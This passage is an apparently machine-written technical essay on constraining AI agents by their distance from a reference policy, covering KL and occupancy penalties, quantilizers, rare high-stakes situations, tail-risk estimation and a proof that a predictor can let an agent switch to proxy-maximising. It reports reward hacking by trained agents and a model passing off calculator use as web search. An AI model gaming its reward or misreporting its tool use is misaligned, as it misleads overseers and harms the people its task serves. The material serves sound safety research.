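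Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, regard this guarantee as weak in the worst case. They imagine an adversary who picks the true reward from all those that have correlation r with the proxy, and they calculate the worst choice for any given policy. The result is a sharper bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence − proxy gain²)

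In the example, the bound from Theorem 5.1 allows the true reward to fall by 0.12 standard deviations. The sharper bound allows a fall of 0.083, which equals the agent's loss. Liu and colleagues still measure distance by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, so their work refines this kind of limit rather than replacing it.

Like the quantilizer's guarantee, both bounds fail if the agent does anything that has zero probability under the reference. Designers also have to guess r, because they can't observe the true reward. Both bounds are measured in standard deviations of the true reward, so they give little protection where stakes are huge or tails are very heavy.

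Theorem 5.1 also does not guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists but the bracketed term is never positive. In those environments, designers who relied on the guarantee would have to keep the reference policy.

### Experiments with both penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty in four simulated environments. In glucose control, the agent gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. In traffic control, the agent drove some of the cars near a motorway entrance. The proxy was average speed, and the true objective was commuting time. In the third environment, the agent set lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy left out their political consequences. In the fourth, a small grid world, a robot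 watered tomatoes but could also stand in a spot from which every tomato appeared watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Both penalties use chi-squared divergence, each with the coefficient that gave the best true reward.

| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
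| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

In glucose control, the action penalty prevented the collapse but did not improve on the reference policy. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. With weaker action penalties, the policy lowered insulin costs but worsened the patient's health. At one intermediate setting, with KL divergence, the true reward was −154.5, about twice as bad as the reference policy's.

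The gap was much smaller in traffic control, where the action penalty achieved 73% of the possible improvement and the occupancy penalty 84%. Without a penalty, a car learned the harmful strategy of stopping on the slip road and staying there so that motorway traffic could keep moving fast. The gap may be smaller because stopping indefinitely is unusual at every step, so a per-step penalty can catch it, whereas each slightly low dose of insulin looks ordinary on its own.

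These results favour occupancy penalties, but the coefficients were chosen using the true reward, which designers in the real world would have to do without. The largest coefficient Theorem 5.1 can give, whatever the correlation, is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. With that coefficient, the occupancy-penalised policy clearly beat the reference in traffic control and tomato watering and roughly matched it in the pandemic. In glucose control it scored −113.3, much worse than the reference's −72.6. Such a heavy penalty should have kept the policy near the reference, so this failure probably came from the training method, not the theorem.

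Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a complex policy exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the reference's, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. To keep training stable, they limited the size of the penalty on any one situation and action, and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the chi-squared divergence. Those extreme values include the rare, large ratios that make chi-squared divergence more protective than KL divergence.

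### Chatbots, tool users and the whole task

For chatbots that give a single reply, the two penalties are the same. Users supply the prompts, so the agent and the reference receive the same mix of prompts and can differ only in their replies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for any f-divergence, the distance between occupancy measures then equals the average distance between replies.

For KL divergence, the penalties still agree if each token of the reply counts as a separate action. The situation before each token is the text so far, which includes every earlier choice. The agent's probability of reaching a given text is therefore the product of its probabilities for each token, so by the chain rule, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the sum of the divergences at each token.

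This property does not hold for an agent that uses tools. The same command may succeed on one day and fail on another, and many different sequences of commands can leave a database in the same condition. The current situation therefore does not identify the choices that led to it, so the distance between actions can differ from the distance between occupancy measures.

If the task again ends after each step with a small fixed probability, the occupancy measure is the distribution of the last situation and action. The last step is only part of the trajectory, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between occupancy measures still can't exceed the KL divergence over the whole trajectory. In the four-situation example, the trajectory divergence averages 0.00003 nats per step, but it totals 0.032 nats over a task that lasts 1,000 steps on average. The divergence between occupancy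 measures is 0.014 nats. The per-step penalty failed because it divided the total by the length of the task. A limit on the total would have restricted the shift from C to D however long the task lasted.

Occupancy measures also have an averaging problem, because they record shares of time. In the example with 10,000 steps, suppose each slip costs $1,000 and doesn't affect later situations. The total variation between occupancy measures is then only 0.00009, the same as for a single step. The basic guarantee still holds, but designers must multiply by the number of steps. This gives 10,000 × $1,000 × 0.00009 = $900, the actual rise in expected loss, from $100 to $1,000.

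If a slip instead leaves the system broken until the task ends, the system is broken about 5% of the time under the reference and about 37% of the time under the agent, so the total variation between their occupancy measures is 0.32. Accumulated harm is therefore easiest to see in occupancy measures when it persists in something that the designers' record of the situation includes.

### Compounding error in imitation

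Researchers who train robots and cars to copy an expert call this kind of accumulation *compounding error*. An early mistake can take the imitator into a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the classic result, which Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose an imitator disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. Over H steps, the chance of a mistake is at most ε × H, and a single mistake could spoil the whole task. If every step is worth up to one point, the loss can reach about ε × H². At an error rate of one in 10,000, the loss can reach about 100 of 1,000 points on a 1,000-step task, and 400 of 2,000 points on a task twice as long.

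The loss grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to repair. Let μ be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is close to leverage, except that it is measured against the expert's choice instead of the best action. In a method called DAgger, the expert shows what to do in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, and the loss grows with μ × ε × H. If no mistake loses more than 2 points, an error rate of one in 10,000 over 1,000 steps leads to a loss of about 0.2 points instead of 100.

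Foster and colleagues show that even without such help, the length of the task need not matter. They measure distance between whole trajectories by the squared *Hellinger distance*, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and R is the range of the total reward, then:

loss compared with the expert ≤ 4 × R × squared Hellinger distance between trajectories

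This bound does not include the number of steps. If the expert and imitator never disagree during a task, nothing is lost, and if they do, the loss is at most R. Both visit the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control. The bound needs no extra term for drifting into unfamiliar situations, because it already counts the first disagreement as a total loss.

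Ordinary training can keep this distance small. A learner that maximises the probability of entire demonstrations needs no more of them for long tasks than for short ones. This holds if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and if the expert's policy is among those it can learn. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound limits the loss to about 1.5% of R, with 99% confidence, whatever the length of the task. Foster and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and less clearly in text generation.

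This doesn't make per-step limits adequate. The loss stays constant because the distance over the whole trajectory does too, so the error per step must shrink as the task gets longer. The training result also concerns a learner that only imitates. An agent that optimises a proxy has an incentive to move away from the demonstrations, and more expert data won't remove it.

Movements of a steering wheel or a robot arm are harder to imitate than text because they vary continuously. An imitator of a perfectly consistent expert will almost never reproduce an angle exactly, so the total variation distance between their actions is 1 however small the error. Engineers instead measure how much the actions themselves differ, rather than how much their probabilities differ. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these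 errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an error grows by 10% per step, a thousandth of a millimetre becomes 14 millimetres after 100 steps.

This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems, each with its own expert. A learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate the expert poorly. In their simulations, doing nothing and acting at random both led to smaller final errors than any of the trained imitators made.

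The result applies to imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and have at most a fixed amount of added noise. It does not cover some common designs in robotics, including policies that carry out several planned actions before taking a new observation. This technique, called *action chunking*, reduced the error in the simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both action chunking and demonstrations that deliberately explore more situations. None of this contradicts the bounds on distributional distance, since the distance was at its maximum from the first step.

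### What a limit on the whole task costs

Limits that designers apply one step at a time fail because small differences add up. Limits on the distance between whole trajectories avoid this problem, as do limits on occupancy measures if designers account for the length of the task. But these limits may prevent an agent from being very useful.

A budget of 0.02 nats over 10,000 steps averages 0.000002 nats per step. In the opening example, it would let the chance of a ruined task rise from 9.5% to only about 16%, but it would restrict improvements just as severely. An agent that always takes a good option which the reference takes half the time uses 0.69 nats on that one decision, which is more than the budget for the entire task. Occupancy measures can be less restrictive, because they don't depend on the order in which an agent did things and give little weight to differences that soon disappear.

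Even so, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that occupancy penalties often couldn't distinguish real improvement from *reward hacking*, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. In each of four small grid worlds, they trained a safe policy only in a version with no exploit, a hacking policy on the flawed proxy, and an ideal policy on the true reward. Using the safe policy as the reference, they then checked whether any penalty coefficient ranked the ideal policy above the other two on proxy reward minus penalty.

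There may be no penalty coefficient that makes the ideal policy score highest. Suppose the proxy gives 0 to the safe policy, 10 to the ideal one and 16 to the hacking one, and that their distances from the safe policy are 0, 2 and 3. The coefficient must be above 6 for the ideal policy to outscore the hacking one, but below 5 for it to outscore the safe one. If the hacking policy scores higher on the proxy and is also closer to the safe policy than the ideal one is, a penalty widens its lead over the ideal policy.

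The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable coefficient existed. Opryshko and colleagues made the policies random in two ways. One was to let the probability of each action rise with its estimated value, and the other was to take the action with the highest estimated value except for an occasional random one. They used both KL divergence and the square root of chi-squared divergence.

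| Randomness and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By value, chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By value, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Occasional, chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Occasional, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Rocks and Diamonds was the only world where the result was the same in every row. Its agent should collect diamonds, worth 1 point each, and avoid rocks, but a switch makes the proxy award 10 points for every rock. In the other worlds, the result depended on details such as how the policies chose at random, so the evidence is mixed.

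The test also compared only three finished policies. Training with the penalty might have found a fourth that outperformed the safe policy without hacking the reward. Something similar happened when Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent in their version of the tomato world. Their reference was a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions, so a much better policy was close to it. The safe policies in the later test were trained only in a simpler world. How much an occupancy limit reduces performance therefore depends on how far the reference is from good behaviour.

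This test does not show that a strict occupancy limit permits disaster. Wherever the safe and hacking policies differed in occupancy, a heavy enough penalty would have favoured the safe one. But Opryshko and colleagues found that such a penalty can also eliminate all of the improvement. Their own method uses no distance limit. Before learning from a surprising experience, it trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without, and compares them using the reward estimates the agent has learned so far. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The resulting agents did about as well as ones trained on the true reward, both in the grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks. But the method needs initial data free of hacking, and it fails if the learned reward estimates for the exploit are already high.

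Many agents also have no natural last step. A coding agent that maintains a company's software may run for years, and even a slight constant difference from the reference will eventually add up to more than a fixed budget for the whole period. Designers could set a new budget each week, but harm could then accumulate from week to week unless someone checks and repairs the agent's work before the next budget begins.

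## Differences confined to rare, decisive situations

An agent's difference from the reference can build up gradually over a task, or it can be confined to one rare kind of situation.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. In one task out of 10,000, a faulty setting means that a routine clean-up command would delete the live database, at a cost of $10 million. The reference is a careful engineer who runs the command in that situation only 0.1% of the time. The agent always runs it, but matches the engineer in every other situation. The average KL divergence is about 0.0007 nats, as with the earlier agent that typed the wrong sign in only one rare situation, and the average total variation is about 0.0001. Yet the expected loss per task rises from $1 with the engineer to $1,000 with the agent.

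Suppose another agent differs from the engineer by a total variation of 0.0001 in every task. It runs the command in at most 0.11% of the dangerous cases, so its expected loss is no more than $1.10 per task. Both agents have the same average total variation, so the basic guarantee limits the extra expected loss of each to $10 million times 0.0001, or $1,000 per task. But the average doesn't show whether the extra loss is 10 cents or almost $1,000.

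A stricter distance measure helps only somewhat if it is still averaged. With a limit of 0.01 on the average chi-squared divergence, an agent could still run the command in 32% of the dangerous cases.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford proved a result in 2002, the *performance difference lemma*, that gives the exact contribution of each situation. Let V(s) be the expected value of what follows from situation s if the reference policy makes all the decisions. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the change in that value if the agent takes action a now and the reference makes every later decision. Write N(s) for the expected number of times the agent reaches s during a task, and Q(a|s) for the probability that it then takes a. The lemma is:

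change in value = sum over all s of N(s) × [sum over all a of Q(a|s) × A(s, a)]

The agent's gain or loss relative to the reference is the sum of how much better or worse its actions are than the reference's in each situation it visits. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves this for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives the version in which later steps count for less.

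The lemma follows from adding up the advantages of the agent's actions over one task. On average, the advantage of each action equals the reward from that step, plus V for the next situation, minus V for the present one. In the sum, every V between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the agent's total reward minus the value that the reference would have achieved, which is V for the starting situation.

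In the server example, the agent reaches the faulty setting once per 10,000 tasks on average. Running the command there costs $10 million, but the engineer's expected loss in that situation is $10,000, so the advantage is −$9.99 million. Multiplying −$9.99 million by 1/10,000 gives −$999 per task, which is the whole change because every other situation contributes nothing.

The reference's own actions have an average advantage of zero in each situation, so the basic guarantee also applies to each situation separately. Let range(s) be the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in s. This is close to the leverage of the decision, except that the reference acts afterwards instead of an agent that always acts well. Then:

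extra loss ≤ sum over all s of N(s) × total variation in s × range(s)

A limit on average total variation restricts N(s) × total variation but does not account for range(s). If $10 million depends on one decision and $10 on each of the others, nearly all of the extra loss can come from that one decision.

The lemma counts the agent's visits, which may be more frequent than the reference's. Suppose the agent habitually moves work to new machines, so that it encounters the faulty setting in one task out of 100. Its expected loss is then $100,000 per task. The lemma attributes only about $100 of this to the habit, because the engineer would nearly always have handled the situation safely. Designers who compared the two policies on a sample of the engineer's tasks would find the faulty setting in only one task out of 10,000, so they need to average over the situations that the agent reaches instead.

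### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Under the lemma, a few situations can account for nearly all the change, but whether they do depends on the environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied such situations as *critical states*. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines criticality on a scale from 0, where every action leads to the same expected return, to 1, where some actions lead to much better returns than others. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance in expected return across actions to find a few states in which a learner should stop experimenting and mostly take the best action it knows.

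*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trained a detector that hides parts of a recorded run to find the states that matter for predicting the return. In a small grid world, the detector gave high scores to the moments around opening a door with a key and much lower scores to the same moments without the key. A situation's importance can therefore depend on what happened earlier.

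How critical a situation is also depends on which actions count as options. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a straight, empty road seems uncritical until swerving into a wall is considered as an option. The paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions. That would suit a learner deciding where to practise, but a safety check that ignored implausible actions could miss the most damaging ones.

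### Decisive tokens

Language models generate text one token at a time, and the choice of some tokens changes the final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed finding these tokens by restarting the text many times from each token and measuring how the distribution of final answers changes. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that this distribution stays nearly constant over long stretches and then changes sharply, sometimes after a single token.

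In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this approach on seven small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems, for a total of 1,610 solutions. From each token position, the researchers generated 64 continuations and measured how many reached the right answer. They defined a *cliff token* as one that lowered this success rate by more than ten percentage points plus a margin for sampling error. In one solution, a model factorising 1,092 wrote a 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations after that token were wrong.

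They then restarted the failed solutions with fresh samples, either just before the first cliff token or just after it. With Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, a single new attempt succeeded 60% of the time when it started before the token and 23% when it started after. Of the 358 solutions that contained a cliff token, 32% still ended with the right answer, usually because later text corrected course or avoided the mistake.

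These studies look at one model, whereas *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a model before and after training, which is closer to the comparison between a reference and an agent. The team took a 32-billion-parameter model and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. At every token of the trained versions' answers to competition problems, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the trained version's next-token probabilities and the original model's. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the version trained under stricter constraints.

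The few remaining differences produced the improvement. When the team replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the original model's answers with the trained model's choices as it wrote, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original's brought accuracy back down. Ordinary training had thus concentrated its changes on decisive choices, although nobody had specified which choices those were. This supports premise 2 more directly than the accidents do, although the changes here were beneficial. The distance over a whole answer may still be large, because even 2% of a 10,000-token answer is 200 tokens.

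It is difficult to find decisive tokens using less compute than restarting the text requires. *Entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is an imperfect guide. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found entropy below 0.01 at about half of all tokens and above 0.672 at only 20%, and describes the high-entropy tokens as forks in the reasoning. But *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that entropy is also high where a model chooses between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution.

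Entropy can also miss decisive tokens. The largest Qwen model that Ko and colleagues tested gave 48% of its cliff tokens a probability above 99%. An overseer who checked only the uncertain choices would have missed these tokens.

### A limit in every situation

Designers can respond by limiting the largest distance in any situation instead of the average. If total variation is at most ε everywhere, the lemma gives:

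extra loss ≤ ε × sum over all s of N(s) × range(s)

For the server agent, a limit of 0.01 in every situation allows an extra loss of at most $10 per task if the faulty setting stays as rare as before. The extra loss could reach $1,000 even under an average limit a hundred times smaller. A ratio cap gives the same kind of protection if it applies to every situation. With a cap of 10, the agent could run the command in at most 1% of the dangerous cases.

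A limit on total variation in every situation is easy to enforce if the reference is a model that can run alongside the agent. At each decision, a program could follow the agent's choice with probability 1% and the reference's choice otherwise. Total variation would then be at most 0.01 in every situation, including untested ones. But over 1,000 decisions, the agent would make about ten of the choices.

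This arrangement makes the agent much less useful. In a task with a single decision, it also gets only 1% of any improvement the agent offers. Like a tight budget for the whole task, the limit also stops an agent from always taking a good option that the reference takes half the time, even if nothing harmful could result. The Qwen team's experiments suggest that the loss would be considerable in practice, since the gains came from large changes at a few positions. A strict limit in every situation would block those changes, though a limit on the average could allow them.

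If designers knew where the high stakes were, they could set the strict limit only there, but finding those situations can take a lot of computing. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on specialised graphics processors to search 1,610 solutions, about two and a half hours each. Their problems also had known right answers and continuations that they could safely run many times, and a server agent's decisions may have neither.

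Designers who don't build in the limit must verify it, and a maximum is much harder to verify than an average. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a kind of situation that makes up one task in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the average. A random sample can therefore give a good estimate of the average even if it misses that situation, but that situation alone may determine the maximum.

### How many trials are enough

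If designers try the server agent on 1,000 random tasks, the chance that at least one has the faulty setting is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. If none does, the agent behaves exactly like the engineer on all 1,000.

Showing with 95% confidence that the agent deletes the database in fewer than one task out of 10,000 requires about 30,000 tasks without a deletion. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of n tasks without a deletion would be 0.9999^n, which falls below 5% at n = 29,956. In general, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A higher confidence level raises this limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on a million variants of mathematics problems, and even when a model never failed, the results showed only that its failure rate was below 5.3 in a million.

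*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that failure probability and expected severity are different quantities, and a record without failures limits only the probability. If a failure would lose $10 million, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows an expected loss of $1,000 per task. Lowering that limit to $1, the engineer's level, would take 30 million tasks without a failure.

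Trials are even less informative if the agent misbehaves only sometimes. An agent that ran the command in 1% of the dangerous cases would delete the database once in a million tasks. Designers who looked only at outcomes would need about three million clean tasks to rule this out. If they could read both policies' probabilities, they could measure the distance the first time they met the faulty setting, without waiting for a deletion. They would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of meeting it.

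All these figures assume that test tasks come from the same mix as real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to meet this condition at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a new model write another. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several releases of GPT-5 models. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

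The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming no rates would change, but they were better for most kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by half or more.

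The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI also warns that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. The chance that it appears is about 9.5%, the same as for the server agent in 1,000 tasks.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a measurable probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities from a small test to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment is to produce a harmful answer.

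Let p be the probability that the worst query in a sample produces the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the sample becomes ten times larger. Suppose −ln p is 8 for the worst query in 100 and 6 for the worst in 1,000 (probabilities of about 0.03% and 0.25%). The factor is then 0.75, and two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, should bring −ln p to 6 × 0.75², or about 3.4, which is a probability of about 3.4%. Their method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

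The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of extrapolating from the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

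Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give an answer that a judging model classes as harmful. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times likelier to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies.

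Their results also show that the risk can differ greatly between situations that look alike. For the model Phi-4, they estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion that it would answer a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When they reworded the question to ask about ways to "belittle" someone for their gender, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 300 million.

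*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare, severe behaviours without access to a model's weights. The method divides a behaviour into stages of increasing severity and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a tenth of random prompts produce a fairly long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. Each stage starts its search from prompts that passed the previous one, so the method can use as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured excessive length and, in the open models, repetition. They caution against reading the results as rates in actual use, because the prompts come from an artificial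 distribution.

These methods rely on signs that appear before a failure. Jones and colleagues' method requires risk to rise smoothly towards its extremes, and Eshra and colleagues' method requires milder versions of the behaviour to lead to severe ones. The server agent would give no such signs, because it matches the engineer exactly until it meets the faulty setting. Jones and colleagues also assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so their forecasts would not cover an attacker who had learned to produce the rare situation at will.

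## Reference behaviour that already makes harmful acts likely enough

A limit on distance only restricts how far an agent can depart from its reference policy, so it can't remove risks the reference already poses. Suppose the reference causes a loss of $1 billion once in a million tasks, an expected loss of $1,000 per task. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make any action up to 100 times likelier, so its expected loss could reach $100,000 per task. At a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day, the disaster would happen about every three years under the reference, but could happen as often as every ten days under the quantilizer.

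Designers could look for a safer reference, but how much this helps depends on how they measure distance. The table shows the largest expected loss per task that each limit allows.

| Limit | Reference causes the loss once in a million tasks | Once in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | $1,000 | $1 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | $100,000 | $100 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.01 | $101,000 | $3,200 |
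| KL divergence at most 0.01 nats | $1.6 million | $800,000 |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | $10 million | $10 million |

Making the reference 1,000 times safer improves the quantilizer's worst case by the same factor. The worst case only halves under the KL limit, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the reference's probability of harm, and it hardly changes under the total variation limit.

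### People as the reference

MIRI suggests a reference that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. This seems safe because people seldom cause disasters. *Embedded Agency* compares such a reference to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be fine.

A quantilizer picks only from the actions that score best on the proxy, and harmful actions may be common among those. Traders who hide losses, for example, may be rare among all traders but common among those who report the highest profits.

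*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, justifies the quantilizer's guarantee by arguing that people writing an objective may forget some possible failures, but ought not to omit mistakes they often make themselves. The discussion below the post considers a case where this could fail. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test, which raises scores but harms learning. If 1% of teachers do this, they make up at most 10% of the top-scoring tenth, but if 10% do it, they could fill that tenth entirely. People who already work under the proxy may therefore be a poor reference for an agent that optimises it.

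A similar problem arises with delegation, because a quantilizer might build or start a separate program that maximises the proxy without restraint. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if it would be bizarre under the reference behaviour. That is reassuring if the reference is a shop assistant, but less so if it is a software engineer, since software engineers routinely start programs that search for the highest score. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too.

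### How the choice of q can go wrong

Designers can choose the wrong q even when the reference is mostly honest. Suppose the reference is a company's sales staff. Of their plans, 90% are ordinary and earn $1,000 each, 9.9% are skilled and earn $5,000, and 0.1% are fraudulent. A fraudulent plan appears to earn $20,000 but ends up costing the company $100,000. The proxy is apparent earnings. The last column of the table shows what happens if the staff have no skilled plans and the other 99.9% are all ordinary.

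| q | Apparent earnings per plan | True earnings per plan | True earnings without skilled plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $1,415 | $1,295 | $899 |
| 0.5 | $1,830 | $1,590 | $798 |
| 0.1 | $5,150 | $3,950 | −$10 |
| 0.01 | $6,500 | −$5,500 | −$9,100 |
| 0.001 | $20,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

Most of the chosen plans are still mediocre at q = 0.5, but a tenth are frauds at q = 0.01. Without skilled plans, fraud is the only way to score well, so every quantilizer does worse than plain imitation. The designers see only the apparent earnings, which keep rising as they lower q. *Embedded Agency* warns of this pattern, in which performance seems to improve until the system fails, possibly all at once.

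One alternative is to choose among all plans whose proxy score is within 10% of the best. This rules out mediocre plans, but in the example it leaves only fraudulent ones. Capping the proxy works better if an honest plan can reach the cap. With a cap of $5,000, skilled and fraudulent plans tie for the highest score. An agent that picked among them in proportion to the reference's probabilities would choose fraud 1% of the time and earn $3,950 on average. With a cap of $6,000, only fraudulent plans would reach it, so the designers would need to know roughly how well an honest plan can do.

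### Predicting a trusted person

Designers can't write down the probability of everything a trusted person might do, so they train a model to predict it. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests using a language model that has had no reinforcement learning, if one trusts it to predict the safe distribution correctly. In 2024, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell released *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which questions whether such a model can be trusted to do that.

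Part of the difficulty is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training a predictor reduces the person's divergence from the predictor, which hardly rises if the predictor gives a little probability to something the person never does. The limit on the agent, however, applies to its divergence from the predictor. If the predictor gives a 1% probability to deleting a live database, so does an agent that copies it. That agent satisfies any limit because its divergence from the predictor is zero, but its divergence from a person who never deletes a live database is infinite.

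A careful predictor has good reason to assign some probability to such actions. Suppose its data cover years of an engineer's work, always with the same cloud provider. The engineer may be careful everywhere, or may be careful only until the company changes provider and then do whatever maximises the proxy. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the change, so no amount of earlier data alters their relative weights, and a Bayesian predictor has only its prior to distinguish them.

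Cohen and colleagues study *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every computable explanation and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Their proof has four steps.

1. Choose an event that has never happened, and a policy that earns close to the highest possible proxy value after it.
2. For each explanation of the person's behaviour, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts this policy. The twin's program is longer by at most some number of bits, Δ.
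3. Each twin begins with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original explanation. The ratio stays the same until the event, because both have made identical predictions.
4. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the proxy-maximising policy gives it, so that policy's KL divergence from the predictor is at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

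If the twins are 20 bits longer, the agent can switch to maximising the proxy for the rest of its life, however long that is, and use only about 14 nats in total. Each action after the switch is further evidence for the twins, so the predictor assigns more probability to similar actions. If the twins were 1,000 bits longer, the agent would need at most 693 nats, which is still less than the 1,000 nats that a penalty coefficient of 0.001 can allow over one answer.

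Δ depends on the length of the program that produces a behaviour, so simple behaviour adds little to Δ even when the actions are complicated. For example, "Search for whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction that may require an elaborate plan. Δ also includes a description of the event and of a number that determines when the search stops. That number depends on the probability of the whole history, so describing it may take more bits as the history gets longer, though the growth can be as slow as logarithmic.

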